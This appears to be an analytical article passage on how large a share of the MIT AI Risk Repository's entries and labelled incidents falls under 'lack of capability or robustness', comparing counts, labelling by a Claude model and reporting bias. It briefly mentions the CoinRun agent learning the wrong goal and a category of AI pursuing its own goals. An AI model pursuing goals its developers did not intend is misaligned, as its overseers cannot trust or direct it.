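A good test would need many borderline entries. A random sample from the whole database would include many easy ones, such as entries on carbon emissions or job losses, and high agreement on those could hide poor agreement around 7.3. Having the coders explain their choices would also help. Two people may agree that the CoinRun agent had the wrong goal and still choose different subdomains because one gives more weight to the unfamiliar levels.

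The Repository's team set out to provide a common frame of reference, not a definitive scheme, so some overlap is tolerable. Two people who disagree about the hospital system can look up both definitions and find that one is talking about a missing skill and the other about a bad goal. Overlap does more damage when someone counts entries. The team also hopes the taxonomies will help organisations standardise how they discuss risk, and the missing test is a serious gap for that use.

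## How large a share of risks and incidents falls under 7.3

Subdomain 7.3 is one of the largest of the 24 subdomains in the database. It held 9% of entries in the first edition (2024), more than any other subdomain. Slattery and colleagues put it at 8% in the current edition, the same share as subdomain 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content". If entries were split evenly, each subdomain would hold about 4%.

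| Subdomain | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2026 | Documents, 2024 | Documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 8% | 59% | 56% |
| 1.2 Toxic content | 6% | 8% | 34% | 33% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 7% | 46% | 49% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 8% | 6% | 63% | 63% |
| 2.1 Loss of privacy | 7% | 5% | 61% | 56% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 5% | 54% | 60% |
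| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 5% | 20% | 26% |

The drop from 9% to 8% may be tiny, since a drop from 8.6% to 8.4% would round to the same figures. Domain 7 as a whole grew from 24% to 26% of entries, and the new subdomain on multi-agent risks, which makes up 3% of entries, could account for all of that growth.

In 2024, subdomain 7.3 appeared in 24 of the 41 documents that had anything to code, fewer than discrimination or privacy. It now appears in 40 of 72 documents, fewer than discrimination or weapons and the same number as privacy. One summary table in the 2024 paper mistakenly omits 7.3 from a list of subdomains found in more than half of documents, though the paper's text includes it.

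### How many entries that is

The percentages could be shares of all entries or only of those the team placed in a domain. In 2024 the team placed 706 of 777 entries, so 9% could mean about 70 entries or about 64. In the current edition it placed 1,506 of 1,725, so 8% could mean about 138 or about 120.

The percentages for the seven domains add up to 101% in 2024 and 100% in 2026, so they are shares of the coded entries. If they were shares of all entries, they would add up to roughly 91% and 87%, because the uncoded entries belong to no domain. The lower figures are therefore correct. Allowing for rounding, 7.3 had between 61 and 67 entries in 2024 and has between 113 and 128 now. Its number of entries has nearly doubled, while the number of coded entries has slightly more than doubled.

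### What the share measures

The share shows how often frameworks give this kind of risk its own heading, which depends partly on how finely they divide the subject. A framework with one heading for "robustness" adds one entry, while one with separate headings for noise, overfitting, adversarial inputs and unfamiliar data adds four, even if both cover the same risks.

Subdomains rank differently by number of documents than by number of entries. Toxic content has as many entries as 7.3, but they come from about 24 documents instead of 40, which is roughly five entries per document against three for 7.3. Cyberattacks and weapons appear in more documents than 7.3 but average fewer than two entries per document. Multi-agent risk is the extreme case, with around 45 entries from five documents.

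The repository team counts the three papers by Weidinger and colleagues separately. All three have entries on toxic content and none has an entry in 7.3, so counting each research group once would probably raise 7.3's share relative to that of toxic content.

The lack of entries in 7.3 for 32 documents doesn't necessarily mean that reliability was considered unimportant. Some have a narrower subject. A 2023 framework by Shevlane and colleagues, a main source for the description of dangerous capabilities, has entries only in 4.2 and 7.2. Others may cover unreliable systems under a different name. For example, the 2024 framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has entries under false or misleading information (3.1), which would include many wrong answers from chatbots.

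The database also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a fault that makes a translation clumsy and a fault that could black out a city each count as one entry. Slattery and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend that future work assess both likelihood and severity, noting that others have already done so for catastrophic AI risks.

The 8% therefore doesn't measure how often AI systems fail, especially not those of 2026, since none of the documents is dated later than 2025. A few of the frameworks are based on real incidents, but the database records each of their categories as a single entry, even if it summarises a hundred incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, one framework by Li and colleagues draws on 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, and another by Stanley and Lettie draws on 135 involving chatbots. Both have entries in 7.3.

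### Reported incidents

The AI Incident Database is a better source on actual failures because it is a public collection of reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. It labels incidents with the Repository's two taxonomies. In July 2026 it listed 253 incidents under 7.3, the most of any subdomain, ahead of 193 under 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The counts for each causal variable add up to 988 labelled incidents, so 7.3 accounted for about 26%, roughly three times its share of the Repository's entries.

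| Subdomain | Labelled incidents | Share of incidents | Share of entries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% | 8% |
| 4.3 Fraud and scams | 193 | 20% | 5% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 115 | 12% | 6% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 105 | 11% | 3% |
| 4.1 Disinformation and surveillance | 84 | 9% | 6% |
| Rest of domain 7 | 8 | 1% | 18% |

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME magazine, contrasts harms caused by a system's limitations, such as an autonomous vehicle failing to detect a cyclist, with harms that technical progress has made possible, such as those from convincing deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio). The vehicle's failure would fit 7.3, while a deepfake scam would fit 4.3 because it depends on the software working well.

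The last row of the table combines the risks from AI systems that pursue their own goals, have dangerous capabilities, can't be explained, might deserve rights or interact badly with each other. Together, these risks have more than twice as many entries as 7.3 but only eight incidents.

This is partly because a framework can list risks that have never occurred, while an incident requires an event that someone can report. Opacity, for example, is a lasting property of a system, and a reporter is more likely to write about the wrong decision it helped hide. Domain 6, on socioeconomic and environmental harm, shows the same gap. It holds 19% of the Repository's entries, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which labels the same incidents, shows no more than three such incidents in any year. Few people would report a slow decline in job quality as an incident.

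Risk entries and incidents also differ in timing, for the same reason. About 22% of the entries in 7.3 concern faults that arise before deployment, such as overfitting, but only 2% of all labelled incidents do. The public usually learns of a training fault when the finished system fails.

The labels may also exaggerate the gap. The definition of 7.3 is broad enough to fit almost any malfunction, and a short news report rarely shows whether a system lacked a skill or had learned the wrong goal. Some of the 253 incidents could therefore be cases of goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agent's.

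### A newer count puts fraud first

The figure of 253 was out of date by late 2026. In November the tracker covered 1,600 incidents, according to its main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The Initiative reports more of these incidents under domain 4 (malicious actors) than under domain 7. The vast majority of those in domain 4 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

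In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 426 incidents in domain 4, or 35% of the total, and put 329 of them in subdomain 4.3 (fraud and scams). Domain 7 had 22%. These figures imply a total of about 1,220 incidents, with about 270 in domain 7, so 4.3 alone had more incidents than all of domain 7, including 7.3.

The AI Incident Database's own labels are probably even older. They cover only 988 incidents, and the accompanying text describes 23 subdomains, which suggests that the labels predate the addition of multi-agent risks in spring 2025. The tracker's earlier version has 143 more incidents in domain 4 than this set, but about the same number in domain 7. Some of the difference could come from relabelling, since the labelling tool has changed.

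The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share attributed to fraud and scams rose every year.

AI systems may have become more reliable, but the smaller share doesn't show that, because a share can fall without any fall in the number of failures. If a database has 40 failures among 100 incidents one year and 40 among 200 the next, the share halves. Something like this seems to have happened here, since Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors grew eightfold after 2022.

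### Who assigns the labels

A language model classifies the incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the tool he built to do this. It sends two requests per incident to a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms, and chooses a domain, a subdomain and the causal codes. For the second, it rates the severity of each harm.

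The model rates severity using only a structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision, so people can check the reasoning behind a label.

Mylius added the severity scale because the Domain Taxonomy has no categories for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property, which policymakers would probably want to know about. His spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. That figure doesn't cover errors in subdomain labels, so it doesn't show how many of the 253 incidents belong in 7.3.

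The tracker's pages are hard to reconcile on how reliable its labels are overall. According to one page, the tool's labels agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and an article on the subject is forthcoming. According to the main page, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

Even if the first claim is right, its value depends on how well the experts agree with each other. If two experts would often disagree about whether a chatbot's invented answer belongs in 3.1 or 7.3, the labels from a tool that matches them will be just as uncertain. Such disagreement matters less for the comparison with fraud, where a human culprit usually makes the label obvious.

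### Which failures get reported

The incidents are a selective sample. The AI Incident Database collects news coverage and merges reports of the same event into one incident. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database. He also attributes part of the rise in incidents to closer media attention.

This probably distorts the figures for 7.3 more than those for fraud. A stock-ordering program that is wrong by a tenth every week fits the definition of 7.3, but it doesn't make the news as a car hitting a cyclist does, and its owner may never notice. Ordinary failures like this are mostly missing from the database. However, fraud goes unreported too, because victims of scams may be too embarrassed to come forward.

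News interest also shifts. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the database. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined. Some of that reflects a real increase in deepfakes, but editors may also have become less interested in driverless car errors as they became familiar.

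Official reporting will fill only part of the gap, because the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents.

Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often people used the systems, which can't be determined from a collection of news reports. Two hundred and fifty failures in a thousand uses would be far more alarming than the same number in a billion. Mylius is working with the AI Incident Database and a group at Arcadia Impact on a framework for interpreting the reports. It uses techniques from disease surveillance, where officials also have to estimate the size of a problem from only the cases that reach them.
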